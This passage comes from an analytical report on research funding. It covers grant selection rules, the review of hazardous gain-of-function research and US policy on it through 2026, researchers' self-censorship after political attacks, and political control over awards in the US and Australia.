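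The wider spread of results is encouraging, because a funder of high-risk research should expect it, but the reason for it is less certain. Vingre argues that the lottery weakened the link between funding and applicants' past citations and strengthened the link with signs of novelty. A fair draw can remove a jury's bias against novel proposals, but it can't favor them over others in the same pool. Any further preference for novelty must come from the screening, the jury, or who applies. Hiding applicants' names would also weaken the link with past citations, with or without a lottery. The spread may also partly reflect the small, short grants, which pay for a first test of an idea and not a full research program.

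A partial lottery does little to help a proposal that one hostile reviewer has pushed below the minimum needed to enter the draw. It can also tempt scientists to submit more and weaker proposals, because each one that passes gives them another chance of winning. The lottery that Villum holds before review is especially vulnerable to this because an expression of interest takes little effort to write. The foundation forbids several members of a research group from submitting the same idea and otherwise trusts applicants not to game the process.

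### Long support for people

Funders that use directors, tickets or lotteries still choose among projects. A scientist who wins a risky grant this way may face a cautious panel again a few years later, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the NIH renews riskier work less often. A funder can remove much of this pressure by choosing a scientist, funding her for a long period, and letting her decide what to work on. She doesn't have to describe each project in advance, so reviewers can't mark it down for being risky. If her first idea fails in its second year, she has time to try another.

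The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a large private funder of biomedical researchers in the United States. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the institute's investigators with scientists who depended on NIH grants. The institute appointed investigators for five years at a time, judged them leniently at the first review, and let them change direction. A typical NIH grant paid for a specific project, and scientists had to show results from it to win a renewal.

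Azoulay and colleagues compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with scientists who had similar records and had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as Pew and Searle scholarships, but did not become investigators. A comparison with ordinary NIH grantees would mostly have shown that the institute picks excellent scientists. The team gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators before their appointment, a technique called propensity-score weighting.

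They then compared how each group's output changed over time. Suppose the appointees went from two highly cited papers in one period to five in the next, while the comparison group went from two to three. The estimated effect of the appointment would be (5 − 2) − (3 − 2), or two papers. This calculation removes any fixed difference between the groups and any changes that affected both.

In the preferred estimates, the appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The share of a scientist's papers that reached the top 1% therefore rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39 = 1.41). Appointees also moved into new topics more often.

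The appointees also had 35% more failures, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that the scientists took more risks and were not just rising stars whom the institute had spotted early. But the appointees published 39% more papers overall, so the share that failed barely changed. The evidence for greater risk-taking comes more from the new topics and from the growth in top papers without a fall in the share of failures.

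Wang calls this study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work. It is stronger than the evidence for tickets or lotteries because it has a plausible comparison group and measures results at the very top. However, the institute's committees may have seen promise that was not yet visible in a publication record, and weighting by past publications can't correct for that. Howard Hughes investigators also receive generous budgets, prestige and detailed feedback, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the funder's patience.

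The scheme may also work less well for other scientists. Both groups in the study were elite, and scientists that successful may need little supervision. A funder that gave thousands of researchers the same freedom would find it harder to notice who had stopped trying. Choosing people by their track records also favors those who have already had a chance to build one, so an unknown engineer with one very good idea might do better with a golden ticket.

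Longer grants also mean fewer new ones each year. An agency that can support 1,000 scientists at once makes about 333 awards a year if each lasts three years, but only 200 if each lasts five. NSF research grants last about three years on average, but the agency now encourages researchers to ask for up to five when the science justifies it. It also plans to test whether award length affects the quality and ambition of the results. If NSF randomly assigned longer and shorter awards with the same annual budget to similar scientists, it could measure the effect of time separately from that of money.

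| Selection rule | Who decides | What happens to reviewer disagreement | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program director | One employee recommends and the agency's head approves | The director reads the reviews and can side with one supporter | At ARPA-E, no clear short-term difference between low-scoring and high-scoring projects, with wide margins of error |
| Golden ticket | One reviewer, subject to the funder's final approval | One strong supporter outweighs the other reviewers | Interviews and surveys of Villum grantees; on conference papers, a lone supporter did no better than chance |
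| Partial lottery | Reviewers decide which proposals enter and chance picks the winners | The draw ignores it, but one bad score can still keep a proposal out | In Germany, the jury's favorites did no better than proposals drawn by lot; in Austria, citations varied more than in conventional programs |
| Long support for people | Reviewers choose a scientist, who then chooses the projects | Reviewers may disagree about the scientist but don't vote on each project | Howard Hughes investigators produced about twice as many top papers as expected, though they also had more money and prestige |

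## Review of research that could cause harm

Golden tickets and strong program directors help a proposal that most reviewers would reject. Hazardous research can need a way to block a proposal that reviewers like, because a whole panel may admire an experiment that nobody should do. In the best-known case, in 2011, two NIH-funded teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Their experiments started a long argument about who should decide whether to fund such research, and the United States has rewritten its rules several times since.

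### Why merit review misses hazards

A panel for a proposal like this would be mostly virologists. They are best placed to judge whether the experiment will work, but some of them run similar experiments and would put their own future grants at risk by calling the method too dangerous to fund.

Reviewers without that conflict still have to judge a proposal's merit rather than its hazards. NIH study sections do comment on biohazards, but they check whether the laboratory would protect its staff and surroundings, not whether anyone should do the experiment at all.

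Averaging reviewers' scores can also hide a safety objection that should stop a project. Suppose nine virologists give a proposal a 1, the best score, and one biosafety specialist gives it a 9 because the pathogen could escape and start a pandemic. The average is 1.8, which is still an excellent score.

The portfolio argument for high-risk research also works against funding research that could cause harm, because each extra project adds to the danger. If a scanner project fails, the funder loses only its grant, but an escaped virus could kill people who had no part in the experiment. If, hypothetically, 20 laboratories each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that started an outbreak, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% a year and 18% over a decade. Experts dispute the real odds. But a panel that reviews one proposal at a time sees only a single laboratory's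 0.1% annual risk.

Funders have therefore added a hazard review, a separate assessment of the harm that a project could do.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause worked only if officials recognized which projects it covered. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that they missed some, because the NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have maintained that this work fell outside the definition.

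In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a permanent procedure. Scientific review still came first. If an agency then wanted to fund a project that it "reasonably anticipated" would create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, it had to refer the proposal to an HHS review group. The group's members were federal officials with backgrounds in science, biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health. They considered, for example, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the work was ethically justifiable. They then advised the funding agency, which made the final decision. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms-control group's scientific working group, thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

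According to Reason, the group reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never saw the Wuhan work.

The high approval rate is weaker evidence of laxity than it looks, because agency staff chose which proposals to refer and may have sent only those they expected to pass. The number of dangerous proposals they failed to refer matters more, but nobody knows it. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the referral test. The auditors found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed subjective and inconsistent readings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. HHS therefore could not be sure that it was reviewing every proposal it should.

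### Wider rules that barely took effect

Another gap in the 2017 definition was that it covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and virulent, so a virus that killed a small share of a very large number of people might not qualify. In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended including any engineered virus that could overwhelm the health care system, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The board also wanted wider oversight of "dual-use" research, meaning research with a legitimate aim whose results could also help someone make a weapon. It proposed covering viruses that would threaten national security if they escaped by accident. Its recommendation to end the 2017 framework's blanket exemption for surveillance and vaccine work alarmed many virologists.

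The White House adopted part of this in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal. The policy divided research into two categories and sent only the more dangerous one to a department-level group. Proposals to recreate extinct pathogens would face the closest scrutiny. The policy also put more emphasis on risks to plants and animals, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Some researchers had wanted to go further and have an independent agency decide on risky experiments, according to SEJ's *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research*.

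In January 2025, the NIH announced that it would apply the policy from May 6, in a notice it has since rescinded (NIH, 2025). On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that called for a replacement policy.

Trump's order also stopped work already under way. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. In June 2025 the NIH said it would end support for such research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. The University of Maine told its researchers that the NIH would suspend all other projects that met the definition. The NIH also required grantees to check their ongoing work.

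According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), officials paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. If the account is accurate, much of the paused research was unlikely to start a pandemic.

### The rules in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier documents behind it. The White House science office approved it on July 20, more than 14 months after the order that had given officials 120 days to write it. Federal agencies may no longer fund any "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

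The ban covers projects that meet two tests. First, a project must seek, achieve, or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, weakening the protection from a vaccine, or recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, it must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. The first test alone would cover a lot of ordinary work. For example, flu vaccine manufacturers adapt viruses to grow in hens' eggs, which arguably changes which hosts the viruses infect. Such work is legal only because it does not meet the second test, which requires a judgment about society as well as biology.

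A related category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, remains open to funding after a special review. A proposal in this category goes through four steps:

1. The lead scientist compares the proposal with the definitions and certifies the result in writing. If it may fall within them, she and a committee at her university prepare an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before applying. The committee needs at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflict of interest.
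2. The funding agency checks the certificate and looks for hazards that the university missed. If it is considering an award, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
3. A single national review body examines these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The agency then decides.
4. If the project goes ahead, the university committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

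A scientist who fails to recognize and report prohibited work may lose her funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Her university faces similar penalties. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the certificates that declare a project harmless. These audits address the weakness the GAO found in 2023, since the old department-level group had no comparable way to look for proposals that nobody had referred.

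The government announced the new system before it was complete. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue detailed guidance. Another passage of the policy, however, allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects paused in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Universities have until mid-January to form their committees, and they cannot submit a proposal in the "potential" category until they have working procedures.

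The NIH is separately revising its laboratory safety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend its guidelines on genetic engineering to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. The agency took comments on the draft until October 19.

### Too little review or too much

People who want tighter control argue that the earlier system let funders oversee themselves in private. HHS did not publish the names of the officials in the 2017 group. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department still did not consistently disclose how it weighs risks against benefits, or how many projects involve these pathogens. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a project was approved carefully.

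Supporters of the research say that it helps scientists anticipate how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines. According to the highlights of the same 2026 report, the GAO found that the research has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but found no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to practical products. These findings make the case for the most dangerous experiments weaker than their defenders suggest, but they have little bearing on the more ordinary work that a broad definition may also stop.

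The American Society for Microbiology is mainly concerned about that ordinary work (ASM, 2026). It supports strong oversight but calls the new definitions broad and the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suspects the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

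The government denies this. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, officials do not intend to impede basic or applied research. The policy also exempts the development of essential medical products and of countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. But a virologist who tracks mutations in a natural flu strain is not directly developing either, and may reasonably want a clearer promise.

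The disagreement is only partly between virologists and everyone else. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter rules for years, cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He told *Science* in 2026 that officials could apply the new policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for a group critical of risky virology, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He considers its gray areas a strength because no list can cover everything biologists may try.

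*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on the likely consequences of the work. A scientist can check a list quickly, but a new or newly altered virus will not be on it. A test based on consequences can cover that virus, though the scientist may not learn whether the policy applies to her work until after she has applied for funding. Agencies could combine the clarity of a list with the broader coverage of a general test by publishing worked examples alongside the test and adding to them as the review body decides cases.

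### What a separate review gains and what it costs

The new body can use knowledge that a study section lacks. Its members are to include specialists in biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and agriculture as well as microbiologists, and intelligence agencies may share information with it. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. Because one body will serve the whole government, it could also consider the combined risk from 20 similar laboratories, which no merit panel can do.

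The review body formally only makes recommendations, but it has something close to a veto. If it finds that a proposal meets the definition of dangerous research, the agency is not allowed to fund it, even if virologists strongly support the proposal.

Even so, the body still relies on the people whose judgment it is meant to check. Under the policy, an outcome counts as possible if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and those scientists will often be virologists. Applicants also still do the first screening, although they have the most to lose from finding that the policy covers their research.

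The most predictable drawback is delay. The ninety days are added to the time taken by merit review and the university's own assessment, though they may not matter much in a project that lasts several years. An emergency procedure is supposed to take 30 days or less, but it is open only to work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The transition has caused much longer delays. A project that the NIH suspended in June 2025 would have lost about 17 months by mid-November 2026, nearly half the term of a three-year grant.

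Vague boundaries add to the delay. A scientist who misses a hazard risks a five-year ban, while one who reports too much faces only more paperwork and a longer wait. Many will report too much and slow down the reviews of proposals that do need attention. Others will avoid the subject. Nobody can observe the vaccines that avoided or rejected research might have produced, or the outbreaks that refusals prevented, so a tally of approvals and refusals can't show whether the body has set the boundary in the right place.

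The review also brings elected officials closer to scientific decisions. The White House has final clearance over every agency's plan for carrying out the policy, and its budget office receives the certificates for potentially dangerous projects under consideration. Funding agencies set up the body that the policy calls independent, and some of its members will be officials. The public bears the risk and elected governments should have a say in it, so none of this is improper. But gain-of-function research is contested as well as hazardous, largely because of the dispute over how COVID-19 began. An official who wants to win that dispute could use a vague definition to help do it. An agency created by Congress whose members serve fixed terms would have more protection from this pressure.

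Congress would also have to act before the ban could cover all privately funded work. At present, universities that receive federal life-science money must look for such research in their laboratories and report it each year, whoever pays for it. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar reviews, so a scientist whose proposal the government refuses could still seek private funding.

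## Public attacks on grants and researchers' self-censorship

A politician can influence research by naming a grant in public and asking why taxpayers are paying for it, even without passing a law or withdrawing money. The funder then has to defend its choice, and the scientist may propose something different next time.

Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, publicly attacked government spending he considered wasteful with his Golden Fleece of the Month Award. One award went to the federal agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson, a behavioral scientist who studied animals to find an objective measure of aggression. Proxmire announced it in a speech and a press release, then repeated it in newsletters and on television. His aide also telephoned the agencies.

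Hutchinson sued for defamation. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection for speech in Congress does not cover press releases and newsletters. It also held that Hutchinson was not a public figure, which made his case easier to prove. According to Oxford University Press' *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, he dropped the suit in return for a financial settlement and a public apology, and Proxmire kept giving out the awards. The ruling gave scientists only limited protection, because a senator can still attack a grant in a floor speech without risking a lawsuit.

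### The 2003 list of NIH grants

The most detailed evidence on how scientists react to such attacks comes from a dispute in which they all kept their grants. In July 2003, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to withdraw NIH funding from five grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected it by two votes. In October, several Republicans asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of those five grants and five others. The next day, a committee staffer who was supposed to send the NIH the list of ten grants mistakenly sent a list of 157 scientists with more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sexual behavior, drug use and other behavior related to HIV.

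The Republicans apologized and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on the list anyway. The review found all the studies scientifically sound, and in January 2004 he defended them in a letter to Congress.

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) examined what the scientists did next. She interviewed 30 of them and used their answers to design a survey, which she sent in 2006 to all 162 scientists the critics had named. Eighty-two (51%) completed it.

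About half of the respondents (51%) said they had since removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. The deleted words included "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange". One scientist wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

About a quarter of the researchers (24%) changed the research itself. Seven percent reframed their studies to make them less sensitive. For example, one scientist switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health in monogamous, married heterosexual couples. Seventeen percent dropped a study or chose not to renew it. The topics they avoided included abortion, condom use and childhood sexual abuse.

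Four respondents changed careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research. But about 10% of the group said the controversy had made them more committed to finishing and publicizing their research. Several called their place on the list a badge of honor, though Kempner found that these scientists censored themselves too.

Respondents were more worried about their field than about their own grants. While 55% agreed that the political environment had made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behavior, only 34% thought the controversy had hurt their own chances. Kempner thinks this was because they expected careful wording to protect them. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again, and in interviews scientists said only federal grants could pay for studies as large as theirs.

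The scientists also said that NIH program officers often advised them to delete the words. A few said the advice amounted to proposing a different project. The NIH was therefore publicly defending its current grants while some of its staff helped scientists make future grants harder to notice.

These findings all come from scientists' own accounts, given two to three years after the events. Kempner counted a change only if the scientist blamed the controversy for it, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. She also had no comparison group of similar scientists who weren't attacked. Scientists routinely adjust their proposals to what funders want, so some would have changed their wording or topics anyway. Kempner acknowledges that the study can't show that the controversy caused the changes.

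The missing replies also leave a lot of room for error. About 42 respondents removed words. If none of the 80 people who did not complete the survey had removed words, the share among all 162 would be 26%, and if all of them had, it would be 75%. For dropped studies, the range is 9% to 58%. The missing scientists could have been more or less cautious than the respondents. Three people declined to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study.

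Even the lowest figure would mean that about 14 scientists dropped or did not renew a study after the attack, although no one lost funding because of it. Kempner did not survey graduate students, scientists without NIH grants, or HIV researchers who were not on the list, so the effect on people who were not targeted is unknown.

### Economists and the flagged words of 2025

In early 2025, newspapers published lists of words that federal agencies were using to screen grants, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) tracked 197 such words in 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so changes in what they write show up quickly.

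Many of the words have technical meanings in economics, such as "equity" for shares in a company and "bias" for a statistical error. The team therefore had a language model classify how each abstract used the words, and counted only papers that used one in connection with gender, race or the environment.

They then compared two groups of American papers. One came mostly from universities where the federal government pays for an above-median share of research spending, and the other from universities that depend less on federal money. As in the study of Howard Hughes investigators, the estimate is the change in one group minus the change in the other. This works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2025.

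After the policy change, the share of papers with a flagged word in a sensitive context fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the less dependent ones. About 11% of all papers in the sample used a flagged word this way, so the drop is nearly a quarter of the usual level. Relative to British universities, the share fell by 3.0 points at the more dependent universities and did not change at the less dependent ones.

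Lost grants are unlikely to explain much of the drop. Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledge federal funding, and the drop remained when Rohner and colleagues left those papers out. It also barely changed when they adjusted for whether a university had closed its diversity office or taken similar steps. They conclude that self-censorship is the better explanation, though they accept that economists may also have been responding to what they thought university administrators wanted.

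The result is fragile. The 2.5-point estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a simpler before-and-after version (2.7 points) passes it. When the team classified economists by their own university instead of by where most of a paper's authors worked, the drop shrank to 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The main estimate also depends on the language model's classifications, because the team found no drop in the share of abstracts with a flagged word when it ignored context. A measure that needs no classification gives the estimate some support. The share of papers with a very high density of flagged words in their full text fell by 1.7 to 2.8 points at the more dependent universities relative to the others, depending on how the team grouped the economists, but only the largest drop is statistically significant.

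The estimate also fell by two thirds between versions. In February 2026, Rohner and colleagues reported a drop of 7.5 points. That version covered 14,412 papers, only 1,623 of them in the more exposed group, and measured exposure by the share of a university's research money that came from the NSF. For the November version, the team counted all federal money, added papers from another archive and another six months, used a different language model, and adjusted for how much economics research each university produces. Some of the difference may be real, since economists may react more strongly to pressure on the NSF than on agencies that rarely fund them. But the estimate changed too much after reasonable changes to the method to be a good guide to the size of the effect.

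The comparison would also miss any self-censorship that was equally common at both groups of universities. And it can't separate the effect of the published lists from the effects of other events in early 2025, such as executive orders and canceled grants.

### Topics avoided because of state laws

*The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports the results of a survey that the research organization Ithaka S+R conducted in late 2025 among researchers at American colleges and universities. By then, 21 states had laws limiting how colleges teach subjects such as race and gender. In those states, 29% of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of state law or policy. Among all respondents, 20% said they had done so, and 8% said they had lost a federal grant in 2025.

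The laws mainly cover teaching, so some researchers may be avoiding topics they can legally study. Researchers in education and nursing were especially likely to report avoiding topics, and mathematicians were especially unlikely to, which is the pattern we would expect if the answers reflected real pressure.

The percentages are unreliable because only about 3% of the people Ithaka S+R contacted responded. People with complaints about politics may have been more willing to answer, although the survey also asked about collaboration and research support. Unless more than two thirds of all respondents came from the 21 states with such laws, some respondents elsewhere must also have said that state policy had put them off a topic. If half came from those 21 states, about 11% of respondents elsewhere would have said so. These people may have moved from another state or been expressing a more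 general worry about politics.

### Disguise and abandonment

A researcher who stops using a flagged word may be doing the same study under a new description or may have abandoned it. Most of the science survives if the study is only disguised, but if it is abandoned, nobody learns what it would have found. In Kempner's survey, disguising a study was about three times as common as dropping one.

Word counts alone can't distinguish a decline in research from a change in wording. Suppose 100 grants mention sex workers one year and 60 do the next. Forty studies may have ended, or all 100 may be continuing, with 40 now describing their subjects as "women at risk". The funder may also have rejected more of these proposals. Government Executive (2026), citing an analysis by the news site Grist, reported that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell about 83%, from 889 in 2023 to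 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. Some scientists had evidently changed their wording, but NSF staff were also approving fewer climate grants, and the counts don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

Comparing a grant's abstracts from two dates gives clearer evidence of disguise, because the study has at least kept its funding. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis of 1,967 NIH grants with abstracts from both 2024 and 2025. Diversity-related words disappeared from the abstracts at ten times the rate of other words.

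Not all of these deletions were self-censorship. Jenna Norton, an NIH program officer speaking in a personal capacity, said that staff had to ask scientists to renegotiate flagged wording before they could receive their money, according to R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*. Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026) also reported that the NIH's checks forced scientists to rewrite proposals. Other researchers, including faculty at the University of Southern California and elsewhere, passed around informal lists of terms to avoid without waiting for a request, Spokesman-Recorder (2025) reported.

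Rohner and colleagues tried to distinguish researchers who dropped a subject from those who only avoided the flagged words, by having a language model judge what each abstract was about without seeing the list of words. For the environment, the results suggest that researchers only avoided the words. Flagged words became less common at universities more dependent on federal money, relative to the others, but papers on the subject did not. However, the share of American papers about the environment fell by about three percentage points relative to British ones. Some American economists may therefore have dropped the subject, but the decline is harder to attribute to federal pressure because it was similar at both groups of universities.

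For gender and race, the team also ran a broader count that included papers discussing the topic without any flagged word. If economists had only changed their wording, this count should have fallen less than the count of flagged words. It fell by almost as much (1.7 points against 1.8), which suggests they abandoned the topics, but neither drop is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Disguising the subject of a grant also makes it harder to track what has happened to a field. Kempner could not use keyword searches of the NIH's public grants database to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because scientists had removed the words she would have searched for. Some of her respondents also complained that they could no longer find the most innovative grants there.

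Self-censorship may also make proposals less accurate. Staff who assign an application about "women at risk" might choose an expert on domestic violence over someone who has recruited sex workers for a study. The domestic violence expert may not think to ask whether the team can find enough participants or keep their identities from the police. If the scientist changed only the title and abstract, reviewers will find the missing details in the full proposal, but by then the NIH may have assigned it to the wrong people. The Danish data suggest that the choice of reviewer matters, since only reviewers who knew the subject well predicted how projects would turn out. None of the studies of self-censorship described here measured its effect on reviewers' scores.

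### The case for public scrutiny

Taxpayers can't opt out of paying for a study they object to, so their representatives have good reason to ask what the study is for. Toomey argued that the grants he named were "much less worthy of taxpayer funding" than research on devastating diseases. Peer review doesn't address that objection, because a study section compares behavioral proposals with each other rather than with cancer trials, and its members have an interest in seeing their own field funded.

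Obscure titles and technical language can also make a trivial project sound important, and a legislator who reads only the title and abstract may not be able to tell. Scientists who disguise their work make this problem worse and give critics a fair reason to suspect they are hiding something.

However, the critics' way of picking grants was a poor test of value. *How Do Scientists React to Controversy?*, by Kempner, quotes Andrea Lafferty of the Traditional Values Coalition complaining of projects that don't "pass the straight-face test". The study of heat-tolerant bacteria in Yellowstone might well have failed that test, while a worthless study with a dull title would pass. If Toomey was concerned that research on sexual behavior gets too much money compared with research on other diseases and health problems, Congress could debate the balance between fields without singling out five scientists.

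Scientists may also have been choosing their words to please funders before 2025. *A natural experiment in economics* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the findings of Rohner and colleagues as showing some threat to science, but also "a lot of 'removing incentives for pandering.'" If an economist had added a few lines on gender only because they might attract funding, little is lost when she removes them. About half of the drop in flagged words did come from papers in which gender, race or the environment was a side issue. But economists who now avoid certain words to stay out of trouble are still writing with officials in mind. Rohner and colleagues can't say whether economists were already censoring themselves before 2025, or in which direction.

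Funders could respond to demands for justification by publishing a plain summary with each award that explains whom the study involves, what it costs and how the results might be used. Legislators could then judge a grant by more than its title. But hostile groups could also find a frank summary easily with a keyword search, so scientists would need to trust the funder to stand by the grant. That trust may be hard to win. Half of Kempner's respondents removed words from their later applications even though the NIH had stood by every grant in 2003.

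## Political control over which grants are awarded or ended

The NIH could stand by its grants in 2003 because its critics had no power to cancel them. Politicians with formal power over research funding don't have to rely on embarrassing an agency.

Political powers over grants differ in how directly they target individual projects. Elected governments set priorities, such as how much to spend on cancer or fusion energy, usually before anyone has applied. But a politician who decides an individual award knows who the applicant is and what she wants to study.

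### Conditions that Congress puts on spending

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, sponsored the restriction as an amendment to the agency's budget. Congress also redirected $2.6 million of that budget, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before.

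The CDC largely abandoned research on guns after the Dickey amendment, although the amendment did not forbid it. Officials who funded a study of gun deaths couldn't know whether a congressman would later call the findings advocacy, and the budget cut had shown that the agency could lose money if they guessed wrong. Congress later extended the amendment's condition to the rest of the health department, including the NIH.

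*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (Stark and Shah, 2017) used the number of deaths from each of 30 causes in the United States to predict how much federal research money and how many papers each cause would attract. Gun violence received $22 million between 2004 and 2015, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, 4.5% of the predicted number.

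The amendment probably explains only part of that gap. Research on falls received even less money relative to the deaths they cause, and Congress had never restricted it. Stark and Shah compared gun research with research on other subjects, rather than comparing it before and after 1996, so their figures can't isolate the amendment's effect.

In 2018 Congress clarified, in a report accompanying a spending law, that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. For 2020 it gave the CDC and the NIH a combined $25 million for this research. Funding resumed even though the original wording stayed in the law, which suggests that the wording had mattered less than the lack of money and the fear of losing more.

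Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, won a stricter condition in the spending law of March 2013. The NSF could fund political science only if its director certified that a project promoted national security or the country's economic interests. The agency asked its review panels to advise on which proposals qualified, and canceled one of the political science program's two competitions that year. The program was small, at about $10 million a year. Congress dropped the condition in January 2014.

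The cancelled grant competition is the clearest effect of the Coburn amendment, but it doesn't show the effect on political scientists who recast their proposals as security research or didn't write one. The amendment also brought Congress's priorities into decisions about individual awards, because the NSF's director had to judge every project by whether it served security or the economy.

### Vetoes by Australian ministers

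Australian law used to let the responsible minister approve or reject each grant recommended by the Australian Research Council, which funds most university research outside medicine. The council ran the peer review before making its recommendations.

Simon Birmingham, as Australia's education minister, rejected 11 humanities projects worth A$4.2 million in 2017 and 2018. The applicants and the public learned of his role only after questions at a Senate hearing in October 2018. In December 2021 the acting education minister, Stuart Robert, vetoed six more projects, including two on China and one on student climate protests. He said they did not offer value for taxpayers' money or contribute to the national interest. He approved 587 other projects in the same round and vetoed about 1%.

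Such a low rate understates the effect on applicants. A historian of China could not know whether her project would be one of the six, and she could avoid the risk by choosing another subject. She also had no published standard to meet, because the minister decided what "the national interest" meant. A veto also comes after the applicant has written the proposal and the reviewers have read it. The NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours to prepare, according to R&D World, so a late refusal there would waste about three weeks of full-time work.

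Australia's parliament curbed the minister's power over individual grants in March 2024. An independent board now approves most of the council's grants. The minister can still block or end a grant on national security grounds, but must tell parliament. The minister also keeps a say over some large research programs, and the government still sets the council's budget and broad priorities.

### What Executive Order 14332 requires

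The United States moved in the opposite direction the following year, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, on August 7 (Trump, 2025). The order covers discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients. These include almost all NIH and NSF awards to researchers.

The complaints in Section 1 of the order include grants that Trump considers ideological, research that other scientists could not reproduce, NIH money that went to the laboratory in Wuhan, and the advantage held by applicants who can afford legal and technical experts. The order describes the result as "unfocused research of marginal social utility" (Government Executive, 2025).

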